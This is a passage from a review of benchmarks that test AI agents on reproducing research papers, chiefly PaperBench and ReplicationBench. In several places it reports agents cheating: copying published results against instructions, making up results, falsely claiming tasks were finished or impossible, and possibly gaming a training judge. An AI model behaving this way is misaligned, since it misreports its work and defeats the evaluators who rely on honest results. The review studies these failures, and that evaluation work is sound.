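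Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authoritative record of what researchers did, and that the paper should explain why they did it. This would help anyone who wants to reproduce the same number. But trying to reproduce a result without the code can reveal that it depends on a choice nobody thought worth mentioning.

A more direct way to measure the effect of missing details would be to run each task twice, once with the paper's description alone and once with the gaps filled in, and compare the scores. PaperBench, which uses machine-learning papers, supplies clarifications from the papers' authors, so its agents have less to guess.

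## Rebuilding machine-learning papers under an expert rubric: PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can rebuild a machine-learning study from the published paper. OpenAI built it from 20 papers selected for special presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent must write all the code and run the experiments, which usually means training models. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need at least several days per paper.

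PaperBench uses rubrics with a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, and a model judge decides whether a submission meets each one. Checking a submission against a single hidden number wouldn't be fair, because these papers often have dozens of results and an agent may reproduce only some of them.

### From the paper to the submission

The agent gets the paper and an addendum in which one of the paper's authors clarifies points the paper leaves open. The addendum also lists parts of the paper that the agent can skip. The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out which results matter most.

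Starace and colleagues chose papers that an outsider could realistically rebuild. They left out papers that lacked essential details, needed several connected machines or required new data from human participants. They then approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help write a rubric. PaperBench therefore can't show how many machine-learning papers contain enough detail to be rebuilt.

The agent can use the internet, but not the authors' code. Each paper has a blacklist of web addresses covering that code and any other reproduction online. After each run, a program searches the agent's log for the banned addresses, and a person checks any matches. In 646 runs, Starace and colleagues found ten violations and scored those runs zero. This search can't detect an agent that remembers the code from its training. The authors' code is online for almost all of the papers, and Starace and colleagues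 warned that memorization might inflate the scores of later models.

In the original experiments, agents had 12 hours, one mid-range graphics processor (an Nvidia A10) and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, which some experiments might need. Other testers can choose their own limits. The agent submits a folder of code that must include a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments from start to finish.

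### The clean replay

The testers copy the folder to a fresh machine with the same kind of processor, run reproduce.sh, and save everything it prints in a log. The judge looks for results only in that log and in files that the script created or changed, so results left over from the agent's own working session earn no credit.

The instructions allow each agent's script to run for up to seven days. Starace and colleagues stopped scripts after 12 hours, but the scripts ran for only five and a half minutes on average. Few of these papers' experiments could finish in that time, so most scripts probably crashed early or attempted only a small part of the work.

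If the script just writes the published accuracy into a new file, the judge might not detect this, because its input excludes the main source code when it grades results. Its input does include the code when it grades other criteria, so the agent should lose credit there for the missing calculation. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes. Some later benchmarks outside machine learning have stricter replay rules.

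### A tree of weighted criteria

Each rubric is a tree that divides the whole paper into its main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements. The judge grades only the requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves. Two engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They kept dividing requirements until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. One leaf, for a paper on reinforcement learning, requires the code to rescale rewards to between 0 and 1, multiply them by 32 and round down.

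There are three types of leaf:

| Leaf type | What the judge decides | Main evidence | Number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Whether the code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | Whether reproduce.sh ran a particular step successfully | Source code and log | 4,076 |
| Result Match | Whether the new results agree with the paper's | Log and new output files | 566 |

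Only 7% of the rubric leaves check a result. Many of those check for a trend rather than an exact number, such as whether removing one part of a method lowers the average score in every setup.

Every branch and leaf is weighted by its importance to the paper, so the number of leaves is a poor guide to their influence. A paper about training neural networks to solve physics equations has 1,963 leaves, nearly a quarter of the total, and another has 69, but each paper counts for one twentieth of the final score.

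To score a branch, the grading program takes the weighted average of the parts below it:

branch score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

Suppose a paper proposes a new rule for deleting the least useful connections in a neural network, and shows that the network stays more accurate than if the connections are deleted at random. A small rubric for it might have two branches, and an agent's submission might do as follows:

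| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (weight 3) | The deletion rule follows the paper's formula | Code Development | 2 | Yes |
| Method | The retraining code uses the paper's settings | Code Development | 1 | No |
| Comparison (weight 2) | The code compares the rule with random deletion | Code Development | 1 | Yes |
| Comparison | The comparison ran and saved both accuracies | Execution | 1 | Yes |
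| Comparison | The new rule gives the higher accuracy | Result Match | 2 | No |

The method branch scores 2/3, and the comparison branch scores (1 + 1)/4, or 1/2. The submission therefore scores (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2)/5 = 60%, even though it did not reproduce the paper's only finding. If reproduce.sh had crashed on its first line, the submission would have lost only the Execution leaf and scored 50%.

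Conversely, if the new rule had come out ahead despite the wrong retraining settings, the submission would have scored 80%, because nothing in the tree makes credit for the result depend on correct settings. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't specify exactly which leaves depend on which, and suggest that future rubrics should.

They give partial credit so that a score can rise gradually as agents improve. If they had counted only results, almost every agent in 2025 would have scored close to zero, as the average scores for each type of leaf show:

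| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

These agents could write plausible code but rarely got it to run as a complete experiment, and they hardly ever matched a result. Even the human experts matched few results. A PaperBench score of 20% or 40% therefore does not mean that an agent or expert reproduced that share of the findings.

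### How far to trust the judge

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built SimpleJudge, which uses a language model to grade each leaf separately. The model reads the paper, the leaf's requirement, the addendum and the files that seem most relevant, then marks the requirement as passed or failed. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, grading costs about $66 per submission.

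To test the judge, Starace and colleagues made a second benchmark, JudgeEval, from attempts to reproduce five papers. Some attempts were written from scratch and others were adapted from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf of the rubrics, and the researchers treated those grades as correct. They scored the judge by F1, which combines the share of leaves it passed that deserved to pass with the share of deserving leaves that it passed. A perfect judge would score 1, and a judge that guessed at random scored 0.49. o3-mini scored 0.83, while o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper.

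o3-mini's accuracy was also 0.83, so it was wrong about roughly one leaf in six. The effect on a submission's score depends on which mistakes it makes. If all leaves have equal weight,

reported score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

where p is the share of leaves that the submission really satisfies, m is the share of those that the judge wrongly fails, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly passes. If m and f were both 17%, a worthless submission would score 17% and a perfect one 83%.

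The weakest agents in 2025 scored under 5%, so the judge must wrongly pass far fewer than 17% of leaves in very poor submissions. Its error rates evidently change with the quality of the work, and five papers are too few to show how. If the judge is slightly too lenient on one agent's style of code, that agent's score could easily rise by several points. The published margins of error, mostly under one point, cover variation between runs but not this kind of bias.

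The judge also performed worst on Code Development leaves, where agents earned most of their credit. Its F1 score was 0.72 on those leaves, compared with 0.82 on Execution leaves and 0.94 on Result Match leaves. This is unsurprising, since the judge can compare a result with the paper fairly directly but has to decide whether code is correct without running it.

Scores vary between runs, which is another reason to be careful with a single score. An agent using o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same paper. Starace and colleagues recommend several runs per paper, but a 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400, so one attempt at all 20 papers came to $8,000 before grading.

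### The code-only variant

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version that grades only the rubric's Code Development leaves. Nobody runs the submission, so neither the agent nor the testers need an expensive GPU. Grading costs about $10 per paper.

o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. Since 0.48 squared is 0.23, differences in its code-only scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its full scores. Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev a preliminary and noisy indication of performance on the full test, and that seems right. An agent can't learn much about its mistakes from code that it has no reason to run, and the version of the test that drops execution also relies entirely on the judge's weakest skill.

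Developers sometimes call both versions "PaperBench", which can make a score look far more impressive than it is.

### The 2025 scores

In the main setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%. The other four models scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming it had either finished or hit a problem it couldn't solve.

Starace and colleagues therefore tried a second scaffold, which removed the model's ability to stop and told it to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. The two models' ranking thus depended on the scaffold, as it often did on CORE-Bench.

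PaperBench also tested eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. The participants could use AI assistants but not the blacklisted websites. On the three papers with attempts that lasted at least 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% at that point, compared with 26.6% for o1. In a longer run, o1 was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day, much as they had in RE-Bench.

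The comparison somewhat favors the humans. They worked on papers they felt confident about, and their score is the best of three attempts, whereas the o1 results appear to be averages. But these advantages don't easily explain o1's early plateau. It gained almost nothing from another 35 hours, and a second or third attempt wouldn't fix that.

### The best scores of 2026

The highest PaperBench score reported in 2026 is 93, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this was the best score in Alibaba's comparison, but doesn't say whether the score is for the full test, the code-only variant or a subset.

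A score of 93% on the full test would mean that the agent had matched the great majority of the results as well as written the code. The same score on Code-Dev would be much less surprising. It would correspond to roughly 47% on the full test according to the straight line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's scores, though a line based on o1 is an unreliable guide to a model this much stronger. The judge may also have changed. If a judge wrongly failed 17% of correct leaves, no submission could score far above 83%, so a score of 93% requires a judge that fails fewer correct leaves. Such a judge could be more accurate than o3-mini, or only more lenient.

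Scores from a full test on a few papers are much lower. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, used three PaperBench papers in a study of whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. Each agent attempted each paper three times, with requested working times from 5 minutes to 3.3 hours:

| Agent | Average score | Attempts with a score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 40.1% | 4 of 9 |
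| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 35.1% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 31.8% | 9 of 9 |

These averages combine attempts that lasted a few minutes with attempts that lasted several hours, so they probably understate what the agents could do in the original 12 hours. They are also a weak basis for ranking the agents. More than half of Astra's attempts have no score, and including them could change its average considerably if they were mostly short or mostly long.

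Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept the original rubrics and judging instructions but used GPT-6 Luna as the judge. They compared it on two submissions with o3, the judge they had used first. The two judges agreed on 97% of the leaves, but Luna scored one submission 5.6 points lower than o3 did and the other 0.7 points higher. A few disagreements on heavily weighted leaves can evidently move a score by several points.

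The replays also took longer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each reproduction script four hours on an H100, a much faster processor than the A10, and six of the 19 scripts were still running at the end. In 2025 the average script had finished in five and a half minutes. Agents now submit experiments that run long enough for a tester's time limit to potentially affect scores.

The new agents are almost certainly better at PaperBench than those of 2025, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The three papers may be easier or harder than the other 17, and the new agents had less time. Testing them on all 20 papers, with 12 hours per attempt, and grading the results with both the old and new judges would resolve much of this uncertainty.

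### Replica: rubrics without the authors

A benchmark that needs several weeks of expert work per paper is hard to enlarge. Starace and colleagues (2025) tried having models such as o1 write complete rubrics, but the results were unreliable. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) automated the process for Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers.

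Each task asks the agent to reproduce one figure. A model finds a chart of results in the paper and blanks it out, and a person checks that the task makes sense. The agent gets the rest of the paper, internet access, one seventh of a powerful graphics processor and 60 minutes. Many of the original experiments would take far longer, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that tests the same claim. This takes more judgment than following a method exactly, but the result can't be graded simply by comparing it with the original figure.

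Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure. The rubric covers how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the tested agent used its computing time, and whether it worked honestly. The judge, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scores each of these from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. Unlike PaperBench's judge, it is an agent. It has ten minutes to examine the code, the record of the tested agent's work and the original figure, and it can also rerun the code.

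To validate the judge, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of agents' attempts from 20 people with a PhD or working towards one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of attempts and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. A simpler judge was also tested, which used the same instructions for every task instead of a separate rubric for each.

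| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the simpler judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and human experts | 0.19 | About 60% |
| Simpler judge and human experts | 0.15 | About 58% |

The rubric judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Falck and colleagues' conclusion that it reliably captures human taste is therefore too strong. The judge was much more consistent than the experts, but it could be consistent and still prefer the wrong things. However, the experts didn't agree much with each other either, and Falck and colleagues deliberately chose attempts on which the two judges disagreed, so agreement could well be higher on ordinary attempts.

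### Training an agent on the judge's score

Falck and colleagues wanted a consistent judge because they used its scores to train an agent called Faraday. They started with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and let it delegate coding to Codex. The model attempted each of 242 training tasks eight times, and the judge scored every attempt three times. Training then made the model more likely to act as it had in the attempts with the highest average scores.

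After this training, Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which were the ones it had trained on. The other 68 tasks, which it had not trained on, come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry. Faraday outscored both models on 60% of these. It used GPT-5.5 as its coding tool, so the training added something to what GPT-5.5 could do on its own.

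But Faraday was trained to score well with the same judge that graded the final test. If that judge tends to overrate, say, neat figures or long lists of robustness checks, Faraday will have learned to produce them. Testing on new tasks can show that Faraday didn't just memorize the old ones, but it can't reveal this problem because the judge's biases still affect the score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no such training, so Replica's score is less trustworthy for comparing Faraday with other agents than for comparing two agents that never trained on it.

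Falck and colleagues argue that a judge looking back over a whole attempt is harder to exploit than a fixed test. That may be true, but eight attempts per task over many rounds of training give a model many chances to learn what scores well with this judge.

There is some evidence that Faraday's improvement is real. Falck and colleagues showed experts 41 cases in which the judge had given Faraday a large lead, and the experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. Random choices would have given about 14. As Falck and colleagues point out, these cases can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average, because they were chosen for its large lead. The researchers also rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback, and its score barely improved. If Faraday had learned only a few tricks that are easy to put into words, better instructions should have closed more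 of the gap.

Some attempts also differ in ways that matter to a scientist. One paper tests whether an agent that has learned skills in the video game Minecraft can use them on new tasks. Faraday had its agent learn the skills first, whereas Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library that included skills for solving the test tasks. Claude's approach could produce a convincing figure without testing the paper's claim. But Falck and colleagues chose this example from the cases with the largest gaps in score, so it doesn't show how often Claude takes such shortcuts.

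A fair test of Faraday would use a judge that had no role in its training, or human experts who rank attempts at randomly chosen tasks without knowing which agent made each attempt.

### SA-Bench: comparing the code with the paper

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use *SA-Bench* to test semantic alignment, or how faithfully a program implements what a paper describes. They argue that a study's final results are a poor test of this because random numbers, software versions and computing budgets can change them, so SA-Bench doesn't run the code.

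The benchmark divides 30 papers from 2025 conferences into 1,491 claims about how to build and run the study. A claim might specify a batch size of 768, a formula, a dataset for the comparison, or the order of two training stages. Language models extracted the claims, and people corrected them and rejected about 17%. The judge, GPT-5.5, compares the code with each claim and gives it one of five scores:

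| Score | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| 1 | A faithful implementation |
| 0.75 | A minor deviation |
| 0.5 | The main logic, with an important step missing |
| 0.25 | A different method in place of the paper's |
| 0 | No implementation, or one that contradicts the paper |

An agent's score for a paper is the average of its scores on all the paper's claims. PaperBench would have to grade each claim as pass or fail, although it could divide the claims further.

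Hu, Pan and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's scores against the code and agreed with about 87%. This is encouraging, but agreeing with a score and its explanation is easier than arriving at the same score independently. Most disagreements were over whether a core method was incomplete (0.5) or missing (0.25).

The best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, averaged only 0.301. PaperCoder plans, analyzes the paper and then writes code. The average across all 12 was 0.221, but that includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old when they were tested, so it doesn't show how well the best agents of 2026 perform.

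Agents did best on claims about numbers (0.29 on average) and worst on claims about the experimental setup (0.16). A number is easy to copy from the paper, but an experimental setup may need a dataset, a rival method and an evaluation program, and the agent can get any of them wrong. For about 41% of the claims that scored zero, the largest group, the code used the right names but did something else. Another 16% had only a placeholder. Hu, Pan and colleagues sorted these cases by searching the judge's explanations for keywords, so these percentages are rough.

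A scaffold that lets the agent run its code and fix errors helped little. OpenHands, which works this way, raised Gemini's average by 0.093 over a basic scaffold, but the other three models' averages by at most 0.014. As on ScienceAgentBench, running the code reveals crashes but not a wrong formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues suggest that scaffolds instead check the finished code against the paper, claim by claim.

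Starace and colleagues also accept that correct code would give the right results, but they think a judge can't tell whether code is correct just by reading it. Their own judge performed weakly on the Code Development leaves, which supports this view. SA-Bench is useful for finding where a program departs from the paper, but a repository that implements every claim and crashes because of one missing file could still get full marks.

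## Recovering hidden numbers from astrophysics papers: ReplicationBench

A benchmark can also grade only the numbers that the agent's code produces, and not the code itself. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the data behind an astrophysics paper and a copy of the paper with its main results blanked out. The agent has to calculate the missing numbers. Despite the benchmark's name, this is re-implementation, because the agent writes new code for the original data.

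### From 20 papers to 111 tasks

Astrophysics suits such a test because most of its researchers do their daily work entirely on computers, and they traditionally make their data and code public. An agent can therefore repeat almost all the work done after the observations, which it couldn't do for a study that needs a laboratory.

Ye and colleagues asked astrophysicists to volunteer papers and approached some authors directly. Every paper had to be peer-reviewed and report several numerical results, and at least one of its authors had to be willing to help. The core results had to take less than six hours to compute on a workstation with four CPU cores and one GPU. If a few results needed a large simulation, the paper's authors supplied the simulation's output as the starting point for the tasks. These rules exclude studies that consist mainly of a huge computation or a new way of collecting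 data.

The subjects include clouds on Mars, the trails that satellites leave on Hubble images, and the maximum mass of a neutron star. Most of the tasks were written by an author of the paper they are based on, which was practical because 17 of the 20 papers share an author with the benchmark. Someone who did the original analysis knows which steps the paper describes too briefly and can add the missing details to the instructions.

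Each paper has between two and ten tasks. Nearly half of the 111 tasks involve preparing data or calculating a summary statistic or measurement, and only five involve a physical simulation or a theoretical calculation. Tasks are rated for difficulty from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks), based on the estimated time they would take an expert who had not worked on the paper. Most are rated between 3 and 5. Only eight are rated 8 or 9, and half of those come from a single paper, so results for the hardest tasks depend heavily on that paper.

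### Counting stars and calculating gravity

One of the easiest tasks, rated 1, uses data from Gaia, a European space telescope that measures the positions and motions of stars. The agent has to count the stars in a table that meet four conditions, and the correct count is 864,268. A star's parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth circles the Sun, must be positive and more than five times its margin of error. The table must also list the star's speed toward or away from the Sun, and the star must lie within 250 parsecs (about 815 light years) of the Sun, measured along the plane of the Galaxy.

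Only the last condition takes much thought. A star's distance in parsecs is roughly 1,000 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds, so a star with a parallax of 3 is about 333 parsecs away. If it lies 60 degrees above the plane of the Galaxy, its distance along the plane is 333 × cos 60°, or about 167 parsecs, so it meets the condition. An agent that used the full distance would exclude it and end up with too few stars.

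The hardest paper describes Abacus, a program that simulates how gravity pulls matter together in the universe. In one task, rated 9, the agent has to write the core of this program from the paper's description and measure how accurately it calculates forces:

1. The agent divides a box of randomly placed particles into 11 × 11 × 11 cells.
2. For each particle, it adds up the pull of every other particle in the same cell and the 124 nearest cells, with a correction for particles that are very close together.
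3. It approximates the pull of everything farther away with a multipole method, which summarizes the contents of each distant cell in a few numbers.
4. It compares the resulting forces with those from Ewald summation, a highly precise method, and calculates a fractional error for each particle.

The error is

e = |F_Abacus − F_Ewald| / |F_Ewald|

where F is the force on the particle. The agent submits the median error, which should be 0.000011, or about 0.001%. A serious mistake at any step would probably make the error much larger. But an agent could also fail by doing too well, because a more accurate version of the method would have a smaller error than the published one.

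### Masked results and the authors' tolerances

To hide the results, Ye and colleagues gave a language model the answers to each paper's tasks and had it copy the paper a paragraph at a time, replacing those numbers. They then had a model search the masked paper for values missed in the first pass. They also removed all the figures. The masking cost less than $5 per paper.

The agent works in a simple scaffold with Python and a command line, and has up to six hours. Its instructions forbid downloading the authors' code, guessing, and falling back on published values. If it can't calculate a number, it must leave the answer empty.

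For each number, the author sets a tolerance, because two correct programs can give different results, for example if they draw different random samples. CORE-Bench's designers based their tolerances on three runs of the same code, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between correct programs. An author can estimate this variation, but some authors may be stricter than others.

An agent gets credit for a task only if every number is within its tolerance. Many tasks require several numbers, such as an estimate and both ends of its uncertainty range. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, another test of number matching, shows the effect of such a rule. Agents matched 71% of the individual values from 16 papers but only 56% of the targets, which can contain several values that all have to match.

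The final score is the share of tasks solved in each paper, averaged across papers. A task from a paper with two tasks therefore counts five times as much as one from a paper with ten.

### Scores and persistence

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 22%. The paper's abstract says that even the best models scored under 20%, which is true of the five older models in this table. The abstract probably dates from before Ye and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures are averages of three attempts:

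| Model | Score | Tasks answered | Correct among those answered | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3% | 93% | 25% | 118 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.3% | 94% | 21% | 91 min |
| o3 | 13.6% | 69% | 19% | 10 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 51% | 21% | 148 min |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 58% | 16% | 16 min |

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the difference between models to persistence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked about twelve times as long as o3 and answered many more tasks, but Gemini ran longest and answered only half of the tasks. Christine Ye, the lead author, writes in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025) that Gemini used its tools badly and wrote inefficient code, so it probably spent much of that time waiting for slow programs.

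The models differ much less in accuracy on the tasks they answered. Agents were more likely to attempt the easier tasks, so o3 would not necessarily have caught up by answering every task.

The ranking also depends on the limits testers set. In an earlier workshop version of the benchmark, *ResearchBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), o3 came first with 20.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.4%. Claude exceeded its time or text limit in 32% of its runs, and each of those runs scored zero. In ReplicationBench, which had a higher text limit and a slightly different set of papers, Claude overtook o3.

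Agents did better on tasks with lower difficulty ratings. Giving harder tasks more weight lowered all five scores in the table by only 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points, partly because just 13 of the 111 tasks are rated 7 or higher.

Success varied a lot between attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rises from 22% to 39% if only its best attempts count, though Ye and colleagues mention three attempts in one place and six in another. Ye attributes the variation to later calculations depending on earlier ones. An agent that selects the wrong stars at the start may get every later number wrong, while another attempt that selects the right stars may solve several tasks at once. She finds the resulting noise annoying but realistic for such long work.

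### Newer models and an unknown ceiling

These models all date from 2025, and the agents of late 2026 would almost certainly score much higher. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted ReplicationBench to the format of Harbor, a program for running many agents on many benchmarks. They compared eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on ReplicationBench and 53 other benchmarks.

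Scores on their version aren't directly comparable with scores on the original. Their version has only 90 tasks, and the list on Harbor's *replicationbench* page has none from three of the 20 papers. Two of those three papers analyze large cosmological simulations. Testers can also run each task separately, in which case an agent doesn't carry a mistake from one task into the next, but it may have to repeat the earlier steps.

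It is unclear how high a perfect agent could score on either version. When Shi and colleagues compared the two versions, five of the 90 tasks consistently timed out. They also had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and rejected about a third as broken. In the workshop version, Ye and colleagues list as a weakness that the reproducibility of the original papers is unverified. They required authors to submit their code, but that doesn't guarantee that a careful outsider would get the published numbers.

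### What the papers' authors saw in the logs

Ten authors read the logs of three models' attempts at their own papers. They rated how well each agent understood the task and how well it carried it out:

| Model | Understanding (out of 5) | Execution (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| o3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.8 |

These ratings probably flatter the agents, because authors with several papers in the benchmark judged the one on which the agents had scored highest.

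Many agents gave up early, wrongly claiming that a task was impossible or needed more computing power. One agent searched the data for a value and stopped when it didn't find it, although it could have worked the value out from several passages in the paper.

Other agents lacked the technical skill to carry out a sound plan. Gemini wrote programs that were too slow for a large set of simulation data, and Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop, failing more than ten times to use a tool. In the workshop version, such technical problems accounted for about 12% of the examined failures, and serious misunderstandings of the assignment for about 15%. In the rest, the agent made some progress before failing, for example because of a mistake in the mathematics or logic.

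Some of these mistakes were hard to spot. One paper studies gas flowing out of galaxies. Glowing gas produces a peak of light at a particular wavelength, and the peak is broader if the gas moves at a wide range of speeds. The paper splits each peak into a narrow and a broad part, then measures the properties of the gas that produced the broad part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the split fairly well in the first task. In the second, it was instructed to use the earlier split, but it fitted a single peak and recorded the broad part as absent. By the fifth task, it was combining numbers from the broad part with numbers from the narrow part, so its final measurements of the outflow were wrong.

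Ye found that agents often write in their comments that they skipped a step or used a substitute answer, so a reader can catch the most obvious shortcuts without being an expert. But she says many of the errors were too specialized for her to notice. An astrophysicist who uses an agent outside their specialty could easily have the same problem.

### Copied, guessed and remembered answers

Ye and colleagues also looked for cheating. In the workshop version, they judged 80% of the runs clean. About 10% raised minor concerns, and another 10% were strongly suspicious or blatant cheating, including some with made-up results. These percentages are rough because, with ten authors and three models, 10% is probably about three runs. Ye and colleagues later improved the instructions and the masking, and say they found no sign of guessing or cheating in the final runs.

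They also measured what agents could gain by cheating. In one experiment, they left the results in the paper. In another, they took away the agent's ability to run code and made it guess every answer:

| Model | Results masked | Results visible | Guesses without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 16% | 5% |
| o3 | 14% | 24% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 22% | 6% |
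| o4-mini | 8% | 23% | 8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score more than doubled when it could see the results, even though its instructions forbade copying them. Agents often copied after several failed attempts to calculate a number. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower with the results visible, which suggests that they rarely copied, but these scores come from a single run. Masking also has gaps. Ye found a handful by reading runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini that had suspiciously high scores.

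Ye and colleagues treat the scores without code as a measure of memorization, though a model may also guess correctly from general knowledge or because the tolerance is generous. They emphasize that every rate is below 9%. That is reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o4-mini scored as high by guessing as it did when it could run code. The normal instructions forbid guessing, so its normal score may not come from guesses, but the experiment gives little reason to think that o4-mini could reproduce astrophysics papers. Ye and colleagues also say that the rates are not a strict upper limit on contamination.

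### For and against grading only the numbers

Grading with a program that compares numbers costs much less than grading with PaperBench's rubrics, and it always gives the same submission the same score. The low cost mattered to Ye because she wanted a benchmark that volunteers in a university department could build and extend.

Ye also doubts that rubrics would have added much. The team had chosen papers whose core results are exact values, so she trusted a direct comparison with those values. Some of the procedures were so subtle that having an expert read the log was more informative than using a rubric. She would consider rubrics for training a model on the tasks, because training benefits from more detailed feedback.

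An agent may get the right number by the wrong method. Agents are told that their method counts as well as their answer, but the automatic score doesn't measure the method. The likelihood of a chance match depends on the task. A wrong selection of stars is very unlikely to contain almost exactly 864,268 of them, but a single rough estimate with a generous tolerance is much easier to match by accident. Asking for several numbers from the same analysis makes accidental matches less likely.

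The same rule also makes agents lose more credit for near misses. In a task about calibrating a radio receiver, the agent has to compare models of increasing complexity using a formula that rewards a good fit and penalizes needless complexity. o3 used a different formula from the paper's. Its results rose steeply to a peak and then slowly declined, as they should, but the peak was in the wrong place. The expert who read the log was impressed and wrote that o3 had replicated the "spirit" of the task, but the grading program gave no credit because the values didn't match the paper's.

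Failing o3 on that step is defensible because the paper states the correct formula. But a rubric could have given credit for the rest of the analysis, so ReplicationBench scores understate how much of the work agents can do, while PaperBench scores overstate it. ReplicationBench's stricter score is more relevant to someone who wants to use an agent's numbers without checking them, but it doesn't help that person find the mistake. Ye now expects the benchmark to be more useful for studying agents' behavior than for ranking them.

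### ReplicationBench-Plus: tasks written by a model

Ye and colleagues also tried a less labor-intensive way to write tasks. ReplicationBench-Plus has 58 tasks from 11 papers whose authors used ShowYourWork, software that can automatically regenerate a paper's core results when it compiles the manuscript. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper and a description of its data, then proposed up to ten tasks with answers, difficulty ratings and tolerances. The researchers instructed it to use only results that the paper states explicitly, avoid answers of zero because they are easy to guess, and prefer a small tolerance when in doubt. Experts then reviewed the proposals and selected the tasks.

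GPT-5 scored highest on the new tasks with 25%, followed by o3 with 23% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on the original benchmark, scored 19%. Each score comes from a single run, and Ye and colleagues warn that scores can vary by about five percentage points between runs, so these results don't reliably rank the models. They think the new tasks are slightly easier than the original ones, perhaps because the papers' authors had already organized their analysis so that software could run it.

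One disadvantage of model-written tasks is that a model reading only the paper can't add details the paper leaves out, while someone who did the original analysis can. The code for all 11 papers is also public on GitHub, so later models may well have trained on it.

Expert reviewers can also miss a badly specified answer. One task asks for the three masses at which merging black holes are most common. For each, the agent must submit a median and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, nine numbers in all. The answer key gives the upper end of each range before the lower end, but the printed instructions mention the lower end first. Ye and colleagues shortened some instructions for printing, so the full version may specify the order. If it doesn't, an agent could calculate all nine numbers correctly and still fail because it listed them in the wrong order.

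## Simulations rebuilt from the paper: PRBench and PaperBenchX

ReplicationBench gave agents real observations to analyze, but many studies in physics and engineering have no such data. Researchers instead write equations for a system such as an atomic nucleus or an antenna, then solve them on a computer to predict what should happen. An agent that re-implements such a study has to generate every number itself, and its code can run without errors even if all the numbers are wrong.

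PRBench (March 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild simulations from physics papers by writing their own programs. In PaperBenchX (October 2026), agents use the specialized simulation software that scientists and engineers rely on.

### PRBench: thirty physics papers

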